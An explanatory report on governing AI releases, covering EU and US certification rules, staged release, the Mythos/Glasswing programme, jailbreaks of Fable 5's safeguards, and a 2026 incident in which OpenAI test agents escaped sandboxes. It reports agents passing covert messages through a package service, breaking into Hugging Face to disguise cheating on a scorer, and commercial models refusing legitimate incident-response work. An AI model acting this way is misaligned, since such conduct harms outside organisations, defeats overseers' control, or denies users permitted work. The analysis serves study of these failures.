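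The European Union's AI Act comes closest to product certification. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one for screening job applicants, a provider must carry out a conformity assessment covering risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most uses the Act lists, the provider checks its own system. An outside body takes part in assessing some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider must judge the residual risk to be acceptable, but the Act sets no numerical limit.

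Lawmakers originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses, and August 2, 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026, but they do not need a conformity assessment to release their models.

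### When a certified system changes

A common objection to certification is that a certificate covers only one version, while AI products keep changing. A certificate for the version of Astra that OpenAI released in September 2026 would have been out of date for many customers by November, when GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

Suppose the dental practice has a good safety case for its assistant. In March the vendor replaces the underlying model, and in June the practice connects a tool that lets the assistant issue refunds. Which change requires a new assessment?

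The new model and the refund tool both affect the case, but in different parts. The new model makes the old tests of the assistant's behaviour unreliable, including any run of 30,000 clean emails. The evidence about the permission check is still good, because the check is ordinary software that the vendor has not changed. The refund tool does not change the model but creates a new way to cause harm, so the practice has to draw another fault tree, with money leaving the practice as the unwanted event.

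This gives the practice a reason to rely on permissions wherever it can. If a person needed two minutes to check each of 30,000 answers, repeating the tests would take 1,000 hours every time the vendor changed the model. An automated grader would be much faster, though somebody would have to check its accuracy.

US medical-device rules let a manufacturer get some changes approved in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what effects they could have. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan. An assistant that only handles bookings and correspondence would not normally count as a medical device, but a similar plan could let its vendor install a retrained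 model that passed an agreed set of tests.

This works best for small, predictable changes. A description such as "whatever model the vendor releases next year" is too vague, and a new model could pass every agreed test while having an ability that none of them covers. The refund tool would probably fall outside a plan written for an assistant that only handles correspondence.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties, which a dental practice might not expect. The booking assistant is probably not high-risk, so neither change would trigger the rule. It might become high-risk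 if the practice used it to decide which emergency patients to see first.

In US government computing, a senior official authorises each system by accepting the risk of running it. Under continuous authorisation, the agency monitors the system's security controls constantly instead of relying on a full review every few years, and the official reconsiders the decision after a significant change, which can include an upgraded component or a new connection. This suits AI products that change often, but it depends heavily on the judgement of an official who belongs to the organisation that wants to use the system. Routine monitoring may also miss a change in behaviour, because a new model can run with the same passwords, permissions and network settings as the old one.

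If the assistant were subject to each set of rules, the results would look roughly like this:

| Rules | New model | Refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | No new application if an approved plan covers the change | Probably outside the plan; a new application if the change could significantly affect safety or the intended use |
| EU high-risk AI | New assessment if the provider had not planned for it and it affects compliance | New assessment if unplanned and it affects compliance or the intended purpose |
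| US government continuous authorisation | Official decides whether the change is significant | Official decides, with the new connection as a likely reason to review |

The approval rules for medical devices and high-risk AI in the table apply when somebody changes the product, not when people discover a new ability or weakness in an unchanged one. The ONR, by contrast, expects operators to update a safety case after incidents, research findings or other new information, as well as after modifications, and to review the whole case at regular intervals. Under a rule like this, the dental practice would have to reopen its case when researchers published an attack that worked on its assistant, even if the vendor had not changed the software.

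## The view that models should be released in stages

Supporters of staged release think some dangers will appear only once a model is in use, however carefully it is assessed beforehand. They want access to widen only as evidence arrives. If a model could help both attackers and defenders, they want defenders to have it first.

### Why widen access gradually

The dental practice's assistant could pass 30,000 tests in English and still mishandle emails in Polish. If the vendor had started with 20 practices, one of them might well have had Polish-speaking patients, and the vendor could have fixed the problem before thousands of other practices installed the assistant.

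Small stages also limit the harm from a problem that nobody foresaw. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice to one user in 1,000 before its developer notices and fixes the fault:

- Release to 1 million people at once: about 1,000 people get the advice
- Release to 5,000 people first: about 5 people get it

Releasing in stages limits the harm only if the developer notices the problem. If none of the five people complains and nobody reads the logs, the developer will open the next stage and about 995 more people will get the same advice.

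The argument for giving defenders a head start is clearest in cybersecurity. A flaw in a web browser is dangerous until the browser's maker fixes it and people install the fix. A model that is good at finding flaws helps whichever side uses it first. If browser makers have the model for three months before criminals do, they can fix much of what it finds, which makes it less useful to criminals.

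Staged release also lets a developer begin releasing a model when nobody can calculate its risk well enough to certify it. In an early stage, 50 software companies can benefit from the model while the developer collects the missing evidence.

### What a stage needs

Some gradual releases are meant to manage demand rather than risk, and developers learn about their server capacity from them. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it phased the model into its subscription plans because it expected more demand than its computers could handle.

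A stage improves safety only if the developer decides in advance who will get access, what it will monitor, what evidence would justify the next stage, and what would make it withdraw access. The dental practice could do this with its AI assistant. For a month, the assistant drafts replies for one receptionist, who corrects them. The manager counts the drafts that needed correcting and checks whether any would have revealed a patient's records. If none would have, and fewer than one draft in 50 needed correcting, the assistant may send appointment reminders by itself. If it ever attaches the wrong file, it goes back to writing drafts.

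Without a condition for starting the next stage, the practice would probably move to it when the month ended or when the receptionist got tired of checking. A frontier developer has stronger reasons to hurry, because it has customers waiting and competitors about to launch.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

Utah applied this method to medicine in 2026. On October 5, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of physician review:

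| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the AI's decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla 12 months of relief from certain state rules, but only for the service in its proposal. The state does not endorse the AI. Patients who are physically harmed can still seek a remedy under any law the agreement leaves in force.

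The rule of three shows roughly what each limit can establish. If physicians find no mistakes with the first 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the AI makes mistakes with fewer than 3% of patients. After 500 patients without a mistake, the figure falls to 0.6%. This assumes that later patients resemble the early ones and that the reviewing physicians notice mistakes.

A rarer problem could easily be missed. If the AI makes a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that it makes none with the first 500. Physicians would then have to catch the problem in the weekly sample. Suppose the AI writes 2,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks 50 of them. The AI would make about two serious mistakes a week, and the sample would have only about a 5% chance of including one. Finding the first would take about 20 weeks on average, and by then about 40 patients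 would have had a bad prescription, unless one of them complained sooner.

This is probably acceptable for acne creams. The treatments are mild, patients can see whether their skin is getting worse, and the short list prevents the AI from prescribing anything much more dangerous. The same limits would be far too loose for blood thinners.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which an AI from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has higher limits. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the AI's output in real time for the first 250 patients and retrospectively for the next 1,000. The state's Medical Board worried that the AI would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that the pilot was still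 in its first phase, in which a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. Their reply is reassuring about the first phase, but the Board's concern applies mainly to the later phases, when no physician approves renewals beforehand.

### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release of language models began with GPT-2, which OpenAI feared people would use to write fake news and spam. In 2019 the company published the weights of four increasingly large versions: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model.

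OpenAI released a more capable version of the model at each stage and let anyone download it, so it could delay the next version but not withdraw the previous one.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to defenders through a programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

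Anthropic had already used the model to find thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

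Anthropic hoped to release models of similar ability to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. It planned to try the new safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model. That is a sensible use of stages, since a safeguard failure does less damage on a weaker model. However, Anthropic did not say how well the safeguards would have to perform.

Access then changed several times in six months:

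| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview, for defensive work |
| June 2 | About 150 more | Same model; new partners first had to meet security requirements |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with new safeguards; Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, with fewer |
| June 12 | No customers | Anthropic suspended both models after a US government order |
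| July 1 | The public again | Fable 5, with an additional safeguard |
| August 21 | Business customers using a code-scanning tool | Results from Mythos 5, without direct access to it |
| October 6 | Security professionals who qualify | Three tiers of access with reduced blocking |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer criterion for the June 2 expansion than the company offered in April. A successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners an attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity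 agency also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI chose to give access to many more people than Anthropic did, with less scrutiny of each. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations. On April 14, a week after the Mythos announcement, it added tiers that give more powerful tools to users who complete more verification. The highest tier received GPT-5.4-Cyber, which has fewer restrictions on sensitive security work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts this approach with Anthropic's release to about 40 organisations.

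OpenAI also needs to monitor how people use the model, because an identity check predicts what they will do with it less reliably than it establishes who they are. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company may limit access for customers who do not let it keep their data, or who reach the model through another company's platform, because it sees less of what they are doing. This might inconvenience a security firm with confidential clients, but a developer cannot learn much from a release stage if it cannot see how the model is used.

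OpenAI used the same programme for GPT-5.5. The company describes the programme as an "identity and trust-based framework" and still restricts some requests, even from verified defenders.

Anthropic's April approach suits a model whose dangers its developer does not yet understand well, because 50 large organisations are fairly easy to supervise. OpenAI's approach is fairer to small security firms unknown to AI companies. By October, Anthropic had moved partway towards OpenAI's approach, with tiers that security teams can apply for. Mythos 5.2, the latest version, is available to vetted organisations through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

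### What changed before Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. For Fable 5, Anthropic extended its classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests and attempts to bypass the safeguards. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. The same happens when a user appears to be training a competing model on Fable's answers.

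Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to investigate attacks spread over many requests. In the month before launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards.

The evidence for opening this stage came mostly from attempts to break the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Another outside partner tried single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in brief testing, and Anthropic thinks preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough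 that it can catch the people using them before they do much harm.

This is decent evidence, but the timing is odd. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed for a general release and knew of no other developer that had. On June 9, it judged its safeguards robust enough and released Fable 5. Perhaps the last tests came back that week, or the June 2 announcement was out of date when it appeared. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic had not published a standard that the safeguards would have to meet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

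### The June suspension

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to reverse it. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on June 12 to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

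The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The bypass therefore had not unlocked any capability unique to Mythos-class models.

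Anthropic trained another classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interferes more often with ordinary coding. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

The episode is partly encouraging, because a company withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people within hours. But nobody had agreed beforehand what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawal. Anthropic argued that if governments applied this standard to every company, they would halt nearly all new releases.

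Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft criteria are how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably have scored low on the first. For the most serious jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It would be more useful to know which scores would lead it to withdraw a model.

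### How much the head start helped

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly to give defenders time. In the first update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), dated May 22, Anthropic reports that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. The two versions contained different code and Mozilla may have looked harder the second time, but a tenfold difference suggests that the restricted model gave defenders a capability they could not get from the public one.

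Epoch AI provides some outside evidence too. It counted serious flaws published by 21 major software organisations and found that the June total was more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. It attributes part of the increase to better tools and thinks greater interest in looking for flaws may explain some of the rest.

Fixing the flaws has been much slower. The most complete figures cover open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found there. On November 2, they were:

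| Step | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it was real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or the firms told the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| The maintainers are known to have released a fix | 629 |

Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside review, so some may be false alarms. As far as Anthropic knew, maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws on the list. In May, the figure for high- and critical-severity flaws was 75 out of 530, or 14%. A fix also doesn't protect anyone until people install it.

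Anthropic gives several reasons for the low May figure. Maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before its details become public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But it acknowledges that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. By November many reports were still recent, but the 90-day period could no longer explain most of the shortfall for the flaws reported in spring.

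Some of these flaws would have come to light anyway. VulnCheck, a security company, found that in several cases a fix appeared to have come out before Anthropic reported the flaw, and another firm, AISLE, had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. VulnCheck had earlier counted the public records that mentioned Anthropic and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly linked to Glasswing. That count is a poor guide to the final total, because companies often keep flaws secret until they have a fix.

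It is also hard to say when the head start ended. Fable 5 reached the public nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, but its safeguards were meant to keep the dangerous abilities away from attackers. On June 2, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI had one sooner. On September 3, less than five months after the Mythos announcement, it released Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that Mythos Preview had led in May. Anthropic's forecast may still turn out right, because it was about many companies, but five months is a short time for maintainers to fix thousands of flaws.

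Astra also had safeguards, and OpenAI limited access for advanced cyber work. The more important date for defenders is the release of an open-weight model of similar ability, because attackers can remove its safeguards. That date is less clear. Kimi K2.7 could match Fable 5 on the simple flaws in Amazon's report, but those flaws were too easy to show whether Kimi K2.7 came close to Mythos Preview.

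The head start seems to have helped large companies most, because they had early access, engineers who could write fixes and the authority to change their own code. It mostly gave volunteer maintainers a long list of work to do.

### The leak through a contractor

A head start is worth less if attackers get access too. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that a few users in a private Discord chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access, along with information that hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor, to guess where the model was. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks but still had access two weeks later.

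Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. The Discord group that got in apparently did no damage, but a restriction that failed on its first day would not have stopped a determined government. David Lindner of Contrast Security, a security company, told Fortune that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies and that China had probably obtained it too. His first claim is plausible, but he inferred the second from how easily the Discord group got in, which is reason to worry but does not show that China did the same.

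Lindner also argued that a leak becomes more likely as the group grows. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, independently of the others:

- With 50 organisations: 1 − 0.99^50 = 39% chance of at least one leak
- With 200 organisations: 1 − 0.99^200 = 87% chance of at least one leak

This is a good reason to require partners to meet security standards, as Anthropic did for the June expansion. It also supports the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code and get a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they cannot give the model other instructions. Someone who steals a customer's password gets only a code scanner, which is much less useful to a criminal than the model itself. The thief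 could still learn about flaws in that customer's software.

### Who gets left out

Restricting a model gives its developer power over other businesses. A security company with Mythos can offer clients something that a rival without it cannot. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had Mythos Preview at the time, or at most roughly one in 1,000 of that number.

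An organisation can benefit from a model without having access to it. A dental practice would not know how to use Mythos, but it is safer if the makers of its browser and records software use the model. The people who lose most from a staged release are skilled defenders whom the developer has not chosen or does not know, especially in countries where it has few partners.

The safeguards on public models can also hinder defenders. Anthropic said that less than 5% of Fable 5 sessions triggered them at launch, but this is an average across all users, including novelists and accountants. The rate must be much higher for people who regularly ask about cyberattacks.

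Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran into this problem in July when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours work that it said would usually take days.

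Hugging Face did not name the commercial models at first. Fortune (2026) reports that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to a later Hugging Face report. Anthropic considers an answer from Opus far better than a refusal, but Opus also refused much of this work.

Hugging Face says that its experience is not an argument against safeguards. It advises other defenders to choose a capable model they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. A trusted access programme could also help if the defender has joined beforehand, since a company that has just discovered an intruder can't wait for OpenAI or Anthropic to vet it.

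The attack also showed that staged release, which limits who may use a model, doesn't help if the model can get out of the developer's own test environment. Fortune quotes OpenAI as saying that the models involved included one it had not yet released. Hugging Face was not part of any release stage and had not agreed to take part in a test, but the model reached it.

### Whether to strengthen defences instead

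Some critics think developers and governments should worry less about who has a model and more about what an attacker could do with it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), favoring efforts to make society more resilient over attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Restricting one company's model helps only until a competitor catches up, but a hospital that fixes its software and requires a second login step is safer from all attackers, whether or not they use AI.

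The Glasswing figures strongly support this argument. Anthropic itself concluded that the shortage is now in checking, reporting and fixing flaws, and further restrictions on access would not provide more engineers to do that work. Meanwhile, business customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were fixing their own code. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, warns that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

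Supporters of staged release reply that better defences take time, and that restricting a model is one way to gain that time. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview without safeguards in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws as Mozilla on the same day. Because repairs are slow, each flaw would have been available to anyone with a subscription until it was fixed. These supporters see little sense in choosing between restriction and defence, since Glasswing was an attempt to do both.

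This reply is convincing for software as long as somebody uses the time to secure it. Anthropic later took a step towards this when it announced, in August, $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. Repairs to widely used projects were one priority. The credits pay for the use of a model, but maintainers still need people to check the fixes.

The case for restriction is stronger in biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices, but there is no comparable way to protect a billion people from a new virus, and a vaccine would take months at best. Early access for researchers may speed up work on treatments, but it will not remove the danger before the public gets the model. Anthropic accordingly sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model when it released Fable 5, and planned to lift those safeguards only for a small number of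 researchers.

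## Whether new dangers can be listed before release

Each of the four views relies on a list at some point. A security team using STRIDE lists threats, OpenAI lists the abilities it tracks, and an engineer drawing a fault tree lists the ways an accident could happen. Even in a staged release, the developer needs some idea of what to watch for.

A list of dangers is more useful the more specific it is. "The model may do something harmful that we did not expect" covers every possible surprise but doesn't help prevent any. "An agent may break into another company's computers" gives a developer something to test for. "Agents may leave each other messages in the service that supplies their software" lets an engineer know what to change, but it is also much harder to think of. OpenAI's agents did both of these things in the summer of 2026, and people at the company had foreseen the general danger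 better than the specific way it happened.

### How new dangers escape review

People usually build threat lists from past incidents. Ziosi and colleagues note that many AI incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the incidents that got the most attention rather than the most likely or most harmful ones. Other incidents are missing because nobody has noticed them. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cyber test in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find the relevant records until August.

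Training can also give a model abilities and habits that nobody wanted. A developer knows which tasks it trained a model on, but not everything the model learned from them. If a task is broken and an agent earns a reward by getting around the problem, training strengthens the habit of getting around obstacles, including restrictions. Nobody designed this habit, so a reviewer would not find it in a design document.

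People may not reassess a model when it gains a new affordance. If the dental practice's IT contractor gives the assistant a shared folder for price lists, people may not notice that the assistant can now also use it to pass information to other programs.

Different people often check different parts of a system. Anthropic ran some of its cyber tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet. Three models then compromised the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The danger came from combining a hacking exercise with an internet connection.

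Security teams may also think of the model mainly as something to protect from outsiders, who might copy its weights or manipulate it through prompt injection. They therefore put their strongest defences where outsiders try to get in, and these defences may do little to stop the model itself from escaping.

Finally, the person who sees a warning sign may not understand it. A network engineer may notice strange traffic without knowing how training shapes a model's behaviour, and a researcher who would find the behaviour alarming may not see the network logs.

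### What OpenAI knew before the break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws, and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet access. To install software, agents could use an internal package service that was connected to the internet. The controls were meant to prevent uncontrolled outside connections and track each model's network activity. OpenAI had weighed security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". The arrangement was safe only if agents used the service just for packages and the service could withstand anything they tried, and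 neither condition held.

During May and June, agents found that they could leave notes for one another in the package service. Some also got past their isolation and reached the internet. People at OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | Did not escalate it effectively, as OpenAI later acknowledged |
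| June 27 | Responders traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages through the package service and using it to reach other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 5 | The package service had failed, and responders found an administrator-level break-in | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began repairs |
| July 7 | The repairs were in place | Restarted the cyber tests |
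| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another alert led to ExploitGym | Began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, a few days after the restart. About a week after the attack ended, OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributes the delay to inadequate monitoring.

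The responders on June 27 already knew the most important facts, including that agents were communicating when they shouldn't have been able to, and they let the run continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the package service's failure didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. They treated the service much like any faulty product. OpenAI blocked the known flaws and reported the main one to the product's maker. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but agents reached the internet again by a different route within about a day of the restart and soon had a new board.

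In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, says they "should have", and the dates of the events support that wording.

Two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

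### How much a reviewer could have foreseen

A reviewer could have predicted which tasks would cause the most trouble. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the people who built ExploitGym had warned that some might be impossible. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board:

- Never solved: 93% ÷ 198 tasks = about 0.47% of the discussed tasks for each task in the group
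- Solved at least once: 7% ÷ 700 tasks = 0.01% for each task in the group

On these figures, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI did this analysis afterwards, but the failed attempts were already in its records. On May 8, an agent in training had tried to get past its isolation when it couldn't open the files it needed for a task. A reviewer who knew about the failed attempts and the May 8 incident could reasonably have asked what thousands of very persistent agents would do with 198 tasks they might never solve.

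Warnings also came from elsewhere. In April, Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment and reached the internet, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told it to try to escape, so the test showed what the model could do, not what it would do unprompted. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned at a conference on July 1 that models might "try to help you in an overzealous fashion" by taking control of the system they were running on. It also quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had received warnings about a breakaway hacking incident after earlier tests.

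A reviewer in June would have found the details much harder to predict. Press accounts often described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the METR and Redwood investigators found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of setting up the message board. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. They expected the scorer to check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check.

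### Which mechanisms the incident supports

The evidence is strongest that warnings reached people who did not understand their significance. OpenAI now acknowledges that agents' behaviour can fall between the usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. The amount of data also made the warnings harder to recognise. Shostack + Associates' *Lessons from the OpenAI/HuggingFace AI Security Incident* cites press interviews in which people familiar with OpenAI's training said that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with data from several tests running at once. The firm, which specialises in threat modelling, concludes that "Volume overwhelms everything, especially judgment." Volume plausibly explains the missed signs in May, but is a less plausible explanation for June 27, when responders had found the message board and understood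 its purpose.

OpenAI also had chain-of-thought monitors but did not run them on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably true, although OpenAI has since improved the monitors' ability to detect exactly this kind of behaviour.

There is good evidence that training produced habits nobody had asked for. OpenAI had taught its models to share work through an approved tool, and it believes this taught them to look for other agents even when the tool was switched off. During one training run that contributed to the prototype, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. Agents also earned rewards for getting around restrictions when their tasks were broken. OpenAI reconstructed this from its records and describes no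 comparison with a model that had not been given the teamwork training, so the cause is likely but not certain.

The package service illustrates the problems with affordances and with checking parts separately. OpenAI gave agents the service so that they could install software, which also gave them a place to leave messages. It had tested the sandbox, and Bhardwaj's talk shows how much thought went into making sandboxes hard to escape, but The Stack's account suggests that the company paid too little attention to a connection it had deliberately allowed. Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed the problem either. Working together, the agents reached milestones that METR thinks they could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest.

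OpenAI had given some thought to its models as a threat, and not only as things to protect. Its network controls covered outgoing connections, and Bhardwaj had described a model attacking its own sandbox. But the response of July 5 fits this mechanism fairly well. OpenAI closed the known routes and restarted tests with the same prototype. If a human intruder had created an administrator account, the company would presumably have tried to work out what the intruder wanted and whether they would come back.

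Reliance on past incidents is the weakest explanation, because there had been several precedents. On July 16, before anyone knew who was responsible, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched an "agentic attacker" scenario that the industry had been forecasting. It did not know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. The forecast was right about the kind of attack, but Hugging Face had not considered that it might come from another company's safety test.

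### Whether familiar security principles would have been enough

Many security specialists think OpenAI needed to apply old principles properly rather than discover new ones. SANS Institute's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things* summarises a panel on the incident. On the panel, Joshua Wright, who teaches security, said that no technique in the attack was new, and Ciaran Martin called the incident a failure of testing and containment. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise recommends isolating anything that runs code, limiting each program's access and using credentials that expire quickly.

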